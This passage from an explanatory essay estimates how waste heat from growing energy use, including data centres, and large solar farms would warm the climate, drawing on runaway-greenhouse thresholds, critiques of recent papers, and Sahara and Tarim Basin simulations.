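The figure of 0.8 is based on research into carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Doubling it adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, so each watt per square metre eventually causes 0.77°C of warming, with a range of roughly 0.6 to 1°C.

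Measurements of the present climate give a slightly lower number, 0.69°C per watt. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, and the human effect on the Earth's energy balance at 3.10 watts per square metre. The Earth still absorbed an average of 1.12 watts per square metre more than it radiated over 2013 to 2025, so the warming has offset only 1.98 watts, and 1.37 divided by 1.98 is 0.69. The ends of Forster and colleagues' range for the human effect give 0.5 and 1.1°C per watt. The range is wide mostly because scientists don't know how strongly soot, sulphates and other particles in the air cool the planet.

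Raising today's 0.04 watts per square metre to 1 watt would take 510 TW, which is 25.5 times present use, or 4.7 doublings.

| Added heat (W per m²) | Power (TW) | Doublings | Warming without feedbacks (°C) | Warming at 0.8°C per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 510 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | 640 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3.75 | 1,900 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 3 |
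| 7.5 | 3,800 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 15 | 7,700 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 12 |

The last two columns show the warming once the oceans have fully adjusted, in addition to the warming from greenhouse gases. Climate feedbacks amplify the warming from waste heat, so it takes 1.4 fewer doublings of energy use to reach a given temperature than it would without them. Five doublings in the use of energy that adds heat would warm the Earth by a degree, and each further doubling would double the warming.

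Balbi and Lingam cite one group of ecological models that suggests a rapid warming of about 6°C could collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species that could stand the heat would still lose the species they depend on. They also cite research suggesting that at about 12°C, large parts of the Earth could become too hot for humans and most other mammals to survive. A habitability limit between these two levels allows about eight doublings. The exact number is uncertain because nobody knows whether 0.8 still holds in a climate that much hotter.

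Reiner Kümmel's *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (2024) puts the limit far lower, at a "heat barrier" of about 300 TW. Kümmel says waste heat at that level would probably change the climate even without greenhouse gases, and he calls the barrier the ultimate thermodynamic limit to growth in the biosphere. At 0.8 degrees per watt per square metre, 300 TW would cause about half a degree of warming. Greenhouse gases from human activity have already caused nearly three times as much, and the economy has kept growing. Kümmel's barrier is a sensible level at which to start worrying, and a society might well adopt it as a limit, but physics doesn't prevent anyone from exceeding it.

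### Heat released at the ground

Using 0.8 for waste heat assumes that a watt from a power station warms the planet as much as a watt from carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide acts through the whole depth of the atmosphere and all over the globe, while most waste heat enters the air near the ground, in and around cities.

For the planet as a whole, it is reasonable to assume that a watt of waste heat causes about as much warming as a watt arriving at the top of the atmosphere. In both cases, the Earth must warm until it radiates one more watt to space, and the warming increases water vapour and reduces ice. Balbi and Lingam argue that heat released at the surface should, if anything, warm the ground more than the same amount arriving at the top of the atmosphere, because some of that energy would never reach the ground.

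Li and colleagues find that a watt per square metre of waste heat typically warms the air in a city's streets by only about 0.01 degrees, one-eightieth of the global figure. Street air warms less because it passes on about 100 watts per square metre to the air above and to walls and pavements when it is a degree warmer than they are. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it to space, and it radiates just 1.25 to 3.3 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming. The two findings are consistent, because the heat that leaves the street is still in the atmosphere and counts towards the global balance.

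Waste heat warms cities noticeably because it is concentrated there. It has reached 1,590 watts per square metre in central Tokyo in winter, and up to 6,000 over the area of a data centre building in Phoenix, Arizona. The figure of 0.01 degrees of warming per watt per square metre describes small changes averaged over a neighbourhood, so applying it to the data centre would wrongly give 60 degrees of warming. Waste heat usually has the most effect at night and in winter, when the air mixes less. In summer, people in a hotter city run their air conditioners harder, which releases more heat into the street and can warm the city further.

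The height at which heat enters the air also matters. In simulations of cities, changing the release height can change local warming by up to a factor of ten. A robot economy's heat might come out of tall cooling towers, rooftop vents or pipes into the sea, so warming near its factories is harder to predict than the global average. For the global average, 0.8 remains the best available figure. If it were a third too high or too low, any given amount of warming would come about half a doubling later or earlier.

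### Climate simulations

Mark Flanner's 2009 study is an early attempt to put realistic waste heat into a modern climate model. Flanner took each country's consumption of fossil and nuclear energy, spread it across the country according to where people live, and added rough daily and yearly cycles. The model released all of this energy as heat into the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

Waste heat averaged 0.028 watts per square metre globally in 2005, but 0.39 in the continental United States and 0.68 in western Europe. Estimates for Japan and the Netherlands were higher, at 2.1 and 4.2. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from NCAR, the American research centre where Flanner worked, puts waste heat at about 1 percent of the warming effect of greenhouse gases globally, and at up to 40 percent of the local effect of carbon dioxide in the most industrial regions.

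Flanner ran the model with the waste heat released in 2005 and with projections for 2040 and 2100. The 2005 and 2040 runs produced no significant continental warming, though the air warmed where waste heat exceeded 3 watts per square metre. In the 2100 run, waste heat averaged 0.19 watts per square metre globally, and the industrial continents warmed by 0.4 to 0.9°C. At 0.8°C per watt per square metre, the same heat would warm the whole Earth by only 0.15°C. Heavily industrial regions can therefore warm several times as much as the global average, and as a robot economy grew, they would reach a given level of warming a doubling or two before the planet as a whole.

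Balbi and Lingam used these results to check their formula. They took the heat released in the United States and western Europe in the 2100 run to be 1.2 watts per square metre, and the formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in the simulation. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because two errors in the formula partly cancel. It assumes that heat can escape only to space, although wind also carries heat from a continent to the oceans and the rest of the world, and it omits feedbacks that add to the warming.

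The simulations are now mainly of historical interest because energy use has grown more slowly than Flanner assumed. The 2040 projection was 0.06 watts per square metre, or about 31 TW from fossil and nuclear fuels. These fuels supplied about 17.5 TW in 2025, and their use would have to grow by almost 4 percent a year to match the projection by 2040. Total energy demand is growing by 1.3 percent a year. The 2100 simulation assumed growth of 2 percent a year after 2040, which brings the total to 97 TW. At the historical pace, the world would not reach that level until next century, but an economy that doubled every year would reach it in less than three years.

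Later work has not overturned these findings or gone far beyond them. Balbi and Lingam report that several climate models, the latest from 2019, project up to about 1°C of warming from waste heat over the next century if energy use keeps growing at its current rate. According to Li and colleagues, who drew on more than 500 publications, most other research has turned to particular cities and heatwaves. The simulations of waste heat only go up to a fraction of a watt per square metre, averaged over the globe. A much larger economy would release tens of watts per square metre, and the closest evidence on the effects of that much heat comes from research on what happens to a planet when its sun gets brighter.

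### The runaway greenhouse

On a planet with oceans, warming eventually stops increasing the heat radiated to space. As the oceans warm, water vapour builds up in the air until almost none of the heat from the surface can escape directly. Heat then reaches space only from the upper part of the moist atmosphere, where the temperature hardly depends on how hot the surface is. The outgoing heat levels off at somewhat less than 300 watts per square metre, compared with about 240 today. If the planet absorbs more than it can radiate, it enters a runaway greenhouse and keeps getting hotter until the oceans have evaporated.

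Abbot and Malani use this threshold in place of Murphy's boiling point. They compare global climate models that represent clouds, moisture and the differences between regions. The runaway starts when sunlight is 10 percent stronger than today in one model and more than 21 percent stronger in another. The difference probably comes from how much of the extra sunlight the clouds reflect in each model.

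If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, these percentages can be converted directly into power. Ten percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is 24 watts per square metre, or 12,300 TW, which is 9.3 doublings above present energy use. Twenty-one percent is about 50 watts per square metre, or 25,700 TW, which is 10.3 doublings above present use. The disagreement between the models is physically large but equals only one doubling of energy use.

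For the time until the runaway starts, Abbot and Malani give

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{f\,(1-A)\,S}{p_0}\right)$$

where *f* is the fractional increase in sunlight (0.10 or 0.21) and the other symbols are the same as in Murphy's formula. At 2.3 percent growth, both values of *f* give about 300 years. They conclude that Murphy's method gets the order of magnitude right, and for dates at historical growth rates that is fair. For the size of the economy it's a worse guide. A runaway would begin at between a tenth and a twentieth of the 264,000 TW that Murphy's formula requires.

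The simple formulas also don't predict the runaway. Balbi and Lingam's equation gives 7 degrees of warming for 24 watts per square metre and 14 degrees for 50. Either would be disastrous for people, but a reader couldn't tell from these figures that the oceans were about to evaporate. The equation keeps *τ* fixed, so it leaves out the collapse of *τ* that causes the runaway.

Balbi and Lingam use a related threshold, the moist greenhouse, which many models place at an average surface temperature of about 330 kelvins (57°C). At that point water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere in large amounts, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. A planet would take millions of years to lose its oceans this way, so the heat would trouble an industrial society long before the loss of water did.

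Industrial growth should stop well short of a runaway greenhouse, because large parts of the Earth would become too hot to live in first. At 0.8 degrees per watt, warming would reach 12 degrees after 8.6 doublings, less than one doubling before the lower of the two runaway thresholds. If waste heat doubled every year, a society that waited until large parts of the Earth were too hot to live in would have months to stop growing before it reached that threshold. The thresholds apply to all added heat combined, so a world already warmed by greenhouse gases would reach them slightly earlier.

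### The "Kelvin limit"

In 2026 Nachtrieb and Smith made essentially the same boiling calculation as Murphy, but with a faster growth rate. They define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 kelvins, and calculate that it is 67 years away if energy demand grows by 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), published in July on DSHR's Blog, also uses the term.

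Nachtrieb and Smith write the time to each of their limits as *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present demand. For the Kelvin limit,

$$k = \ln\!\left[\frac{P_a}{D}\left(\left(\frac{373}{T_0}\right)^4-1\right)\right]$$

*P_a* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, *D* is present energy demand and *T₀* is the present temperature. They give *k* as 10, or 14.4 doublings, which requires a *T₀* of about 255 kelvins, the temperature of a planet with no atmosphere. The Earth's actual surface temperature is 288 kelvins, and using that value lowers *k* to 9.3, or 13.4 doublings, and the 67 years to 62. Leaving out the greenhouse effect doubles the heat the Earth appears able to shed, but at this growth rate it adds only five years.

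The choice of 373 kelvins matters more. The blog post points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before reaching that temperature. If the limit is the runaway greenhouse, 15 percent growth would reach it in 43 to 48 years.

The 15 percent growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. It is the rate for data centres, which use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the world's energy use. The blog post treats their starting figure as the demand from data centres alone. If only data centres grew at 15 percent, they would reach the Kelvin limit in about 106 years. The calculation also counts all energy as added heat, so it would overstate the warming in a world that ran mostly on ground-based solar power. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and the paper presents solar collection in space as the obvious next step.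 Collecting power in space would limit the heat added to Earth only if the industry that used the power were in space too.

### AI and the 6.5-year countdown

Two other papers from 2026 made a much more alarming claim. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu argue that the growth of computing will run into the Earth's limited capacity to shed heat. They correctly count fossil and nuclear power as added heat and leave out wind and solar power. They also suppose that the Earth has a maximum rate of heat release, beyond which ecosystems would collapse abruptly, but they don't estimate it.

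The sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), says that heat from human activity will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. It proposes AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary", scientists' term for an environmental limit that humanity should not exceed. The 6.5 years comes from dividing the heat needed to reach 1.5°C of warming by the heat the Earth gains each year. Warming the climate system by one degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the 0.3 degrees that Zhu and Zhu say remain would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is gaining 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

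This calculation does not include AI. The 1.36 watts per square metre is the Earth's whole energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it radiates, and greenhouse gases are the main cause. Nearly all of this heat comes from sunlight, though Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat". They describe the 6.5 years as the outlook without AI and say that AI's direct heat is currently a minor factor.

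Data centres' electricity use shows how minor their heat is. Data centres of all kinds, including those that have nothing to do with AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of 0.055 TW, or 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The imbalance of 1.12 watts per square metre that Forster and colleagues measured is about 10,000 times larger. If fossil and nuclear power stations supplied all the electricity, the stations' own waste heat would roughly triple the figure, to 0.0003. At the 2025 rate, data centres would need some 80,000 years to release the 1.42 × 10²³ joules, even if none of the heat escaped to space.

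Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which unchecked growth in computing shortens the 6.5 years to four or five. For waste heat to cause this, computers would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over the whole period, starting now, which is 10 to 21 times the world's total energy use.

The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* (2026), which summarises the work of Forster and colleagues, projects that human-caused warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years, sooner than Zhu and Zhu's countdown. Zhu and Zhu's method overstates the current pace of warming, implying 0.46 degrees per decade against the 0.27 that Forster and colleagues find. There is also no good evidence for Zhu and Zhu's claim that the global ecosystem will collapse at 1.5°C, which is a chosen limit. The damage and the risk of irreversible changes grow with every tenth of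 a degree. In the next few years, data centres will affect the climate mainly through the carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them.

Rapid growth could eventually make the heat from computing important, but not within 6.5 years. If data centres' energy use grew by 15 percent a year over that period, their heat would reach only 0.0003 watts per square metre. If it doubled every year, the heat would reach 0.01 watts per square metre, less than a hundredth of the present imbalance. Adding 1 watt per square metre would take a little over 13 doublings of data centres' energy use, compared with 4.7 doublings of the world's total energy use.

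## How covering deserts with solar panels changes the climate

A solar panel warms the planet only by absorbing sunlight that the ground beneath it would have reflected, since the ground would have turned the rest into heat anyway. The panel turns most of the light it absorbs into heat on the spot and the remainder into electricity, which becomes heat where people use it.

Suppose *I* watts of sunlight fall on a square metre of ground. Ground with albedo *A_g* absorbs (1 − *A_g*) × *I*, and a panel with albedo *A_p* absorbs (1 − *A_p*) × *I*, so replacing one with the other adds (*A_g* − *A_p*) × *I*. The panel delivers *η* × *I* of electricity, where *η* now includes the losses from dust, heat and wiring. Dividing the extra heat by the electricity gives the extra heat per watt of electricity, *h*:

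$$h = \frac{A_g - A_p}{\eta}$$

The sunlight cancels out, so *h* is the same in sunny and cloudy places as long as the ground is equally bright.

Researchers usually assume a panel has an albedo of 0.1, according to Science Feedback's *Can solar panels warm surroundings*. The panel in the earlier supply calculations delivers 20 percent of the sunlight it receives as electricity (25 percent efficiency times a performance ratio of 0.8). On bright sand with an albedo of 0.38, each watt of electricity therefore adds (0.38 − 0.10)/0.20 = 1.4 watts of heat, compared with about 3 watts for a nuclear reactor.

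The table uses the earlier estimate that 640 TW of added heat eventually warms the Earth by one degree.

| Surface or source | Albedo | Extra heat per watt of electricity | Electricity that causes 1°C of warming (TW) | Doublings above 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh snow | 0.80 | 3.5 | 180 | 3.2 |
| Nuclear reactor | – | 3 | 210 | 3.4 |
| Bright desert sand | 0.38 | 1.4 | 460 | 4.5 |
| Darker desert | 0.30 | 1.0 | 640 | 5.0 |
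| Grassland | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1,280 | 6.0 |
| Open ocean | 0.06 | −0.2 | none (slight cooling) | – |

For the same warming, panels on bright sand can supply a little over twice as much electricity as reactors (1.1 doublings), and panels on grassland can supply six times as much (2.6 doublings). Water is darker than a panel, so floating panels slightly cool the planet. Panels on permanent snow would supply less electricity than reactors for the same warming.

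Deserts are thus the sunniest places for solar power, but panels also add more heat there than anywhere except on snow and ice. Panels covering the whole Sahara would deliver about 460 TW, the figure in the table. Getting 1,280 TW from grassland would take about 32 million square kilometres, an area larger than Africa.

Better panels reduce *h* because they produce more electricity from the same absorbed light. On bright sand, a panel that delivered 15 percent of the sunlight as electricity would add 1.9 watts of heat per watt of electricity. At 34 percent, about the most a silicon-perovskite panel could deliver after losses, the figure would be 0.8 watts.

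The formula gives an upper estimate because clouds send some of the light reflected by the ground back down and the air absorbs a little. The error is small over deserts because, as Science Feedback's *Deserts cool the planet by reflecting solar radiation to space* points out, their skies are mostly clear and reflected sunlight escapes easily. The error is larger over cloudy grassland.

### Absorbed light and electricity

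Balbi and Lingam have an equation for the same effect that seems to give a much lower answer:

$$Q_s = \left(\frac{A - A_s}{1 - A_s}\right)\mathcal{P}$$

*Q_s* is the extra heat, *A* is the planet's albedo, *A_s* is the albedo of the panels and 𝒫 is the power, counted as all the light that the panels absorb, as if they were 100 percent efficient. With a planetary albedo of 0.3 and perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 0.3 watts for each watt of power, a tenth of a reactor's. However, a panel with an albedo of 0.1 that converts 20 percent of the sunlight to electricity absorbs 4.5 watts of light for each watt of electricity. Multiplying Balbi and Lingam's result by (1 − *A_s*)/*η* converts it to heat per watt of electricity and gives the formula for *h* exactly. For an albedo of 0.3 and ordinary panels, the extra heat is 1 watt per watt of electricity.

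Using the planet's albedo causes a bigger problem when they imagine panels over the whole Earth. They calculate that black panels everywhere would increase absorbed sunlight by 0.3 × 340, or about 100 watts per square metre. But most of the light the Earth reflects bounces off clouds and air, so panels on the ground can't absorb it. The surface receives about 185 watts per square metre and absorbs about 163, so even perfectly black panels could add no more than 22. Panels with an albedo of 0.1 would add only 3 or 4, because they would darken the land and slightly brighten the sea.

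Covering only the land with solar panels would add more heat than covering the whole planet. Land receives an average of 184 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its albedo, including the ice sheets, is about 0.25. Panels with an albedo of 0.1 would absorb an extra 28 watts per square metre of land. This total of 4,100 TW, or 8 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth, would eventually cause about 6.5 degrees of warming. Leaving out Antarctica, Greenland and other ice would reduce the added heat to about 5 watts per square metre and the warming to 4 degrees.

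The panels would supply about 5,500 TW of electricity. Reactors supplying as much would release 32 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, more than the 24 needed to start a runaway greenhouse in the most sensitive climate model. On a more plausible scale, panels over all the world's barren land would supply 760 TW and cause 1.2 to 1.7 degrees of warming, depending on the land's average brightness.

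### Where the electricity goes in a climate model

These estimates treat the Earth as one uniform surface. Real panels would heat or cool particular places, which would change winds and rain. Climate models can simulate this, but most handle electricity in a way that makes their global results misleading.

Climate modelers usually simplify solar panels by giving the ground an "effective albedo". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating the impacts of utility-scale photovoltaic installations*, define this as the panel's albedo plus the share of sunlight that it turns into electricity. A panel that reflects 10 percent of the light and converts 15 percent of the rest has an effective albedo of about 0.24. The model then treats the energy converted to electricity as if it were sunlight reflected back to space.

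Counting a panel's electricity as reflected light is reasonable for a region that exports its power, but not for the whole Earth, where the electricity becomes heat somewhere else. For example, a panel that reflects 10 percent of the light and turns another 30 percent into electricity has an effective albedo of 0.40. Bright sand has an albedo of 0.38, so covering it with these panels cools the desert. The planet still gets warmer, because the panels absorb 90 percent of the light, while the sand absorbed 62 percent.

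The assumed efficiency of the panels can determine whether a model produces warming or cooling. In *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim*, Samanta and Rehfeld (2026) used a fairly simple climate model to simulate covering varying shares of the world's land with panels. Low-efficiency panels warmed the surface, medium-efficiency panels warmed some regions and cooled others, and high-efficiency panels cooled the surface.

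*Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016), by Aixue Hu of NCAR and his colleagues, simulates solar panels on the world's deserts and cities in a future with low greenhouse gas emissions. When the simulation removed the electricity without returning it as heat, the deserts cooled by 2 degrees, desert rainfall fell by 20 percent and the whole Earth cooled by 0.34 degrees. When it released the electricity as heat, mainly in cities, the Earth warmed by 0.09 degrees instead, according to The Cullman Times' *Surprising study finds that solar energy can also cause climate change* (2015), which reports both sets of results. Cities became more than a degree warmer, according to Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015).

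Only the simulation that includes the heat from using the electricity describes something that could happen. The Earth would cool by 0.34 degrees only if people generated a vast amount of power and never used it. Hu considered a simulation with fewer panels more realistic, and in that one the Earth cooled by 0.04 degrees. But according to the newspaper, it also left out the heat from using the power, so it is unclear whether those panels would cool the Earth or warm it.

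### A darker, wetter Sahara

If the panels' effective albedo is lower than that of the sand, the desert warms. The best-known simulation of this is Yan Li and colleagues' *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara* (2018). They simulated the desert covered with solar panels and wind turbines, using a climate model in which plants could spread or die back as the weather changed. The University of Illinois, where Li worked, puts the area at more than 9 million square kilometres and the average output at 79 TW from the panels and 3 TW from the turbines.

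The panels and turbines together warmed the region and more than doubled its rainfall. Most of the extra rain fell in the Sahel, the dry grassland along the desert's southern edge. Turbines increased rain by making the surface rougher, which slows the wind and makes air converge and rise. Panels increased it by darkening the surface. In both cases the rain made plants grow. Plants are darker than sand, so they further increased the warming and the rain. For the wind farms, this feedback accounted for about 80 percent of the added rain.

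The Sahara is dry partly because its bright sand reflects much of the sunlight. The heat the sand absorbs escapes easily through the dry air. The air above therefore loses more heat than it gains locally, and it sinks. Sinking air warms and dries out, so clouds rarely form. Dark panels heat the air near the ground until it rises. The pressure at the surface drops, moist air flows in from the Atlantic, and its moisture condenses as the air rises. Condensation releases heat, which makes the air rise faster and draws in more moisture.

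Much of the Sahara was green during the African Humid Period, which ended about 5,000 years ago. Lu and Smith, in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, say that a feedback between plants and rain, similar to the one in the 2018 simulations, probably kept it green. They report that the simulated feedback began once solar farms covered about 20 percent of the desert.

Yan Li's team found only small effects in other deserts. Unlike most deserts, the Sahara is next to a monsoon that can move north. The same area of panels in Australia or Arabia would add a similar amount of heat per watt but might disturb global rainfall much less.

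### Effects far from the desert

In *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later simulated the effects on the rest of the world. They used EC-Earth, which models the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice and vegetation on a grid of about one degree. They compared the present climate with one in which panels covered 20 or 50 percent of the Sahara, and kept carbon dioxide and land use elsewhere at their 1990 values.

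The model doesn't include the heat that the electricity would release when people used it. The last column of the table adds the warming from this heat, at 0.8 degrees per watt per square metre.

| Share of Sahara covered | Electricity (TW) | Local warming (°C) | Extra local rain (mm per day) | Global warming in the model (°C) | Global warming including used electricity (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
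| 20% | 91 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 218 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Including the heat from using the electricity nearly doubles the global warming. Reactors that produced 91 TW of electricity would warm the Earth by about 0.43 degrees, so by this reckoning Saharan solar power causes about 70 percent as much warming as nuclear power. The formula for *h* suggests a little under half as much. Some of the difference probably comes from plants, which spread over the uncovered sand and darken it.

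The electricity figures are the least reliable in the table, and Lu describes them as a preliminary assessment. They equal about 50 watts per square metre of desert, whereas Yan Li's team got less than 9. To reach 50 watts, panels would have to deliver 20 percent of the Sahara's sunlight as electricity, but Lu and Smith put the share at about 15 percent. Lu and colleagues also estimate that shade from vegetation could reduce output by 5 percent at the lower coverage and 13 percent at the higher one.

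The extra heat also affects the climate outside Africa. The tropics have a narrow belt of heavy rain, where air from the northern and southern hemispheres meets and rises. When the northern hemisphere gets warmer than the southern, the belt moves north. This happened in the simulations, and less ocean moisture reached the Amazon. Lu and Smith say the Amazon lost roughly as much rain as the Sahara gained.

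*Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Photovoltaic Solar Farms on Global Climate* reports that winds and ocean currents also carried more heat towards the poles. Arctic sea ice shrank by 0.7 percent when panels covered a fifth of the desert and by 5.3 percent when they covered half. Northern forests spread towards the Arctic, tropical cyclones became more common near some coasts, and the swings between El Niño and La Niña in the Pacific weakened.

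Power, Lu and Zhang (2023), in *Impacts of large-scale Saharan solar farms on the global terrestrial carbon cycle*, used the same model to study how Saharan solar farms would affect carbon stored on land. In the model, plants and soil in North Africa took up more carbon, especially around the Sahel, while the Amazon basin became hotter and drier and took up less. Changes in rainfall affected carbon uptake more than changes in temperature in both places.

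Solar panels covering the Sahara would affect solar power in other countries. Long, Lu and colleagues simulated panels on 20 percent of the desert and mapped the change in sunlight reaching the ground around the world. In an article for Stuff (2024), the researchers note that a cloudy day can cut a panel's output by 75 percent, so changes in cloud cover matter a good deal. According to ScienceAlert, the places that became cloudier in the simulation include the Middle East, southern Europe, India, eastern China, Australia and the south-western United States. People are now building a lot of solar power in several of these cloudier places. Scandinavia, South Africa, Central and South America and the eastern United States became sunnier.

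It is hard to say how far to trust the predicted effects outside the Sahara. Lu's and Yan Li's teams both found warming and extra rain in the Sahara itself, and these follow from simple physics. The predictions of Amazon drought and changes in cloud come mostly from one group using one model. That model also leaves out dust, which blows from the Sahara to the Amazon and the Atlantic and fertilises both. A greener desert would release less dust, so Lu and Smith think the real effects could be larger.

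### Cooler deserts and less rain

Efficient panels may have the opposite effect on rain. pv magazine's *Large-scale PV could intensify water stress in China's Tarim Basin* (2026) describes a simulation of solar farms by Chinese and European scientists. The basin, in north-western China, is mostly the Taklamakan Desert. The simulated panels covered all of it except protected areas, forests and slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and would generate more electricity than the world now uses. The model had a fine grid of 9 kilometres and, like Yan Li's, let the vegetation respond.

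The simulations included one case without panels and five with panels of different effective albedos. The effective albedo was 0.19 for present panels, which are about 15 percent efficient, and 0.335 for future panels with 30 percent efficiency. The other three cases were extremes, ranging from a nearly black panel to an impossible one that turned 90 percent of the light into electricity.

Panels with efficiencies of 30 percent or more cooled the desert by up to 1.5 degrees. The cooler air sank more and drew in less moisture, so less rain fell. Plants around the edges of the basin died back, which reduced evaporation and low cloud and made the region even drier. Rainfall and runoff fell by more than 30 percent in the populated areas, and soil moisture by 8.5 percent. Many people there depend on irrigated land and on meltwater from shrinking glaciers.

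The method suits this question better than the global one, because power lines would carry most of the electricity out of the basin. The result is consistent with the Saharan simulations, since both follow from comparing the panels' effective albedo with that of the ground. Panels of 15 percent efficiency would make the Sahara warmer and wetter, while much more efficient ones might leave its weather unchanged or make it drier. A builder could in principle choose the mix of panels and bare ground that disturbs the local climate least, but the planet would still gain extra heat.

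### What instruments measure at solar farms

Real solar farms are far smaller than those in the simulations, but thousands of them exist, and satellites can measure how much light they reflect. In *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 116 sites of at least 4 square kilometres. They compared each farm, before and after construction, with a surrounding ring of land that started a kilometre from its edge. Any change in the weather would affect both, so subtracting the change in the ring from the change at the farm left the effect of the farm.

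Albedo fell by an average of 0.016, and by 0.025 on barren land. The largest drop, at a site in Arabia, was 0.088. These drops are much smaller than the difference in albedo between a panel and desert sand, which is 0.2 or more, partly because panels cover less than half of the ground at a typical farm. Satellite pixels 500 metres across also mix the farm with its surroundings. Xu and colleagues cite a ground measurement at a solar farm in the Gobi Desert, where albedo fell by 0.14 from an initial 0.23.

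The best check on the formula for *h* is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *The Albedo Climate Effect of PV Systems* (Schiereck, 2026). Schiereck used satellite images with 10-metre pixels to study solar farms around the world, and kept 157 farms after discarding poor measurements. Their albedo fell by an average of 0.030, while their effective albedo rose by 0.050. The difference, 0.080, is the share of sunlight that the farms turned into electricity. Dividing 0.030 by 0.080 gives about 0.4 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity.

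That is close to the 0.5 that the formula gives for grassland, and it seems reasonable for a sample that includes many kinds of land. It may be somewhat low because the mapped outlines may have included some of the surrounding land. Schiereck suspected this because the farms' albedo changed with the seasons more than the albedo of panels should.

Xu and colleagues found that the surface at solar farms was 0.49 degrees cooler than its surroundings by day and 0.21 degrees cooler at night. On barren land, the daytime cooling was 0.77 degrees. But thermometers at individual farms often show warmer air. Chen and colleagues list field studies in which the air near the ground was 0.2 to 2.6 degrees warmer by day. At night, the results ranged from slight warming to 1.8 degrees of cooling.

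Chen and colleagues' model shows how solar farms can lower the surface temperature measured by satellite and still warm the air. They calculated the heat balance of the panels and the ground separately, with gaps between the rows, and simulated existing solar farms in north-western China over seven summers. By early afternoon the panels reached 49°C. The shaded ground peaked at 35°C, about 5 degrees cooler than it would have been without panels. A satellite measures a mixture of the two, which was on average 0.9 degrees cooler by day. But wind passes over both faces of a hot panel and carries its heat away quickly, so the air 2 metres up was 1.8 degrees warmer. At night the difference nearly vanished, because panels hold little heat.

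Some of the cooling that satellites record may also be a measurement error. Panels emit less infrared radiation than soil or plants at the same temperature, and the standard satellite data aren't corrected for this difference. Xu and colleagues expect that correcting for it would reduce the measured daytime cooling.

A pooled analysis of measurements at many sites, described in pv magazine's *Study finds PV plants reshape land surface conditions*, suggests that solar farms warm the air less than the best-known field studies imply. Air at solar farms was 0.03 degrees warmer over the whole day and 0.34 degrees warmer during daylight, but neither difference was statistically significant. There were significant differences in land surface temperature, which was 0.44 degrees lower, albedo, which was 17 percent lower, and wind speed, which was 30 percent lower.

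The loss of reflected light, rather than any of these temperatures, shows whether solar farms warm the planet. A farm can cool its own soil while adding heat to the Earth, because air and cables carry some of the absorbed energy elsewhere. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, reflected light fell by an average of 48 watts per square metre during the day, while the panels produced 22 watts of electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore came with 2.2 watts of extra heat, well above the 1.4 for bright sand. Hot panels produce less electricity, about an eighth less at 49°C, and the rows probably trap some light that bounces between them and the ground.

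The measured and simulated values therefore run from 0.4 to 2.2, all below a reactor's 3, and they vary mostly because the ground and the panels differ. Using 0.4 instead of 1.4 would increase the electricity available for a given amount of warming by 1.8 doublings, and using 2.2 would reduce it by 0.7 doublings.

### From solar farms to continents

Chen and colleagues argue that the Saharan simulations exaggerate the panels' effect on climate. Those simulations applied the panels' effective albedo to every square metre of a grid cell, as if the panels had no gaps between them. They also left out how quickly panels cool after sunset. In the more detailed model, afternoon cloud cover increased by only 1 or 2 percentage points and total rainfall hardly changed, though more of it fell in heavy storms.

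The criticism is right about today's solar farms. It applies less to a robot economy, which might unroll solar film across the ground without gaps, as Binder proposes. The earlier models would then describe the surface fairly well. Chen and colleagues also simulated farms that occupy a small part of one region, but the Saharan feedback occurs only when panels cover nearly 2 million square kilometres, so their finding that real farms barely affect total rainfall can't show what would happen at that scale.

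Millstein and Menon (2011) simulated darkening enough of California's Mojave Desert to hold solar panels with a peak output of 1 TW. Afternoons there became up to 0.4 °C warmer, and wind patterns changed within 300 kilometres. Averaged over the whole modelled area, the change in the heat leaving the Earth in summer was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. A desert would therefore get noticeably hotter, and windier or calmer, several doublings of panel capacity before the panels measurably affected the world's temperature.

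### Added heat against carbon dioxide

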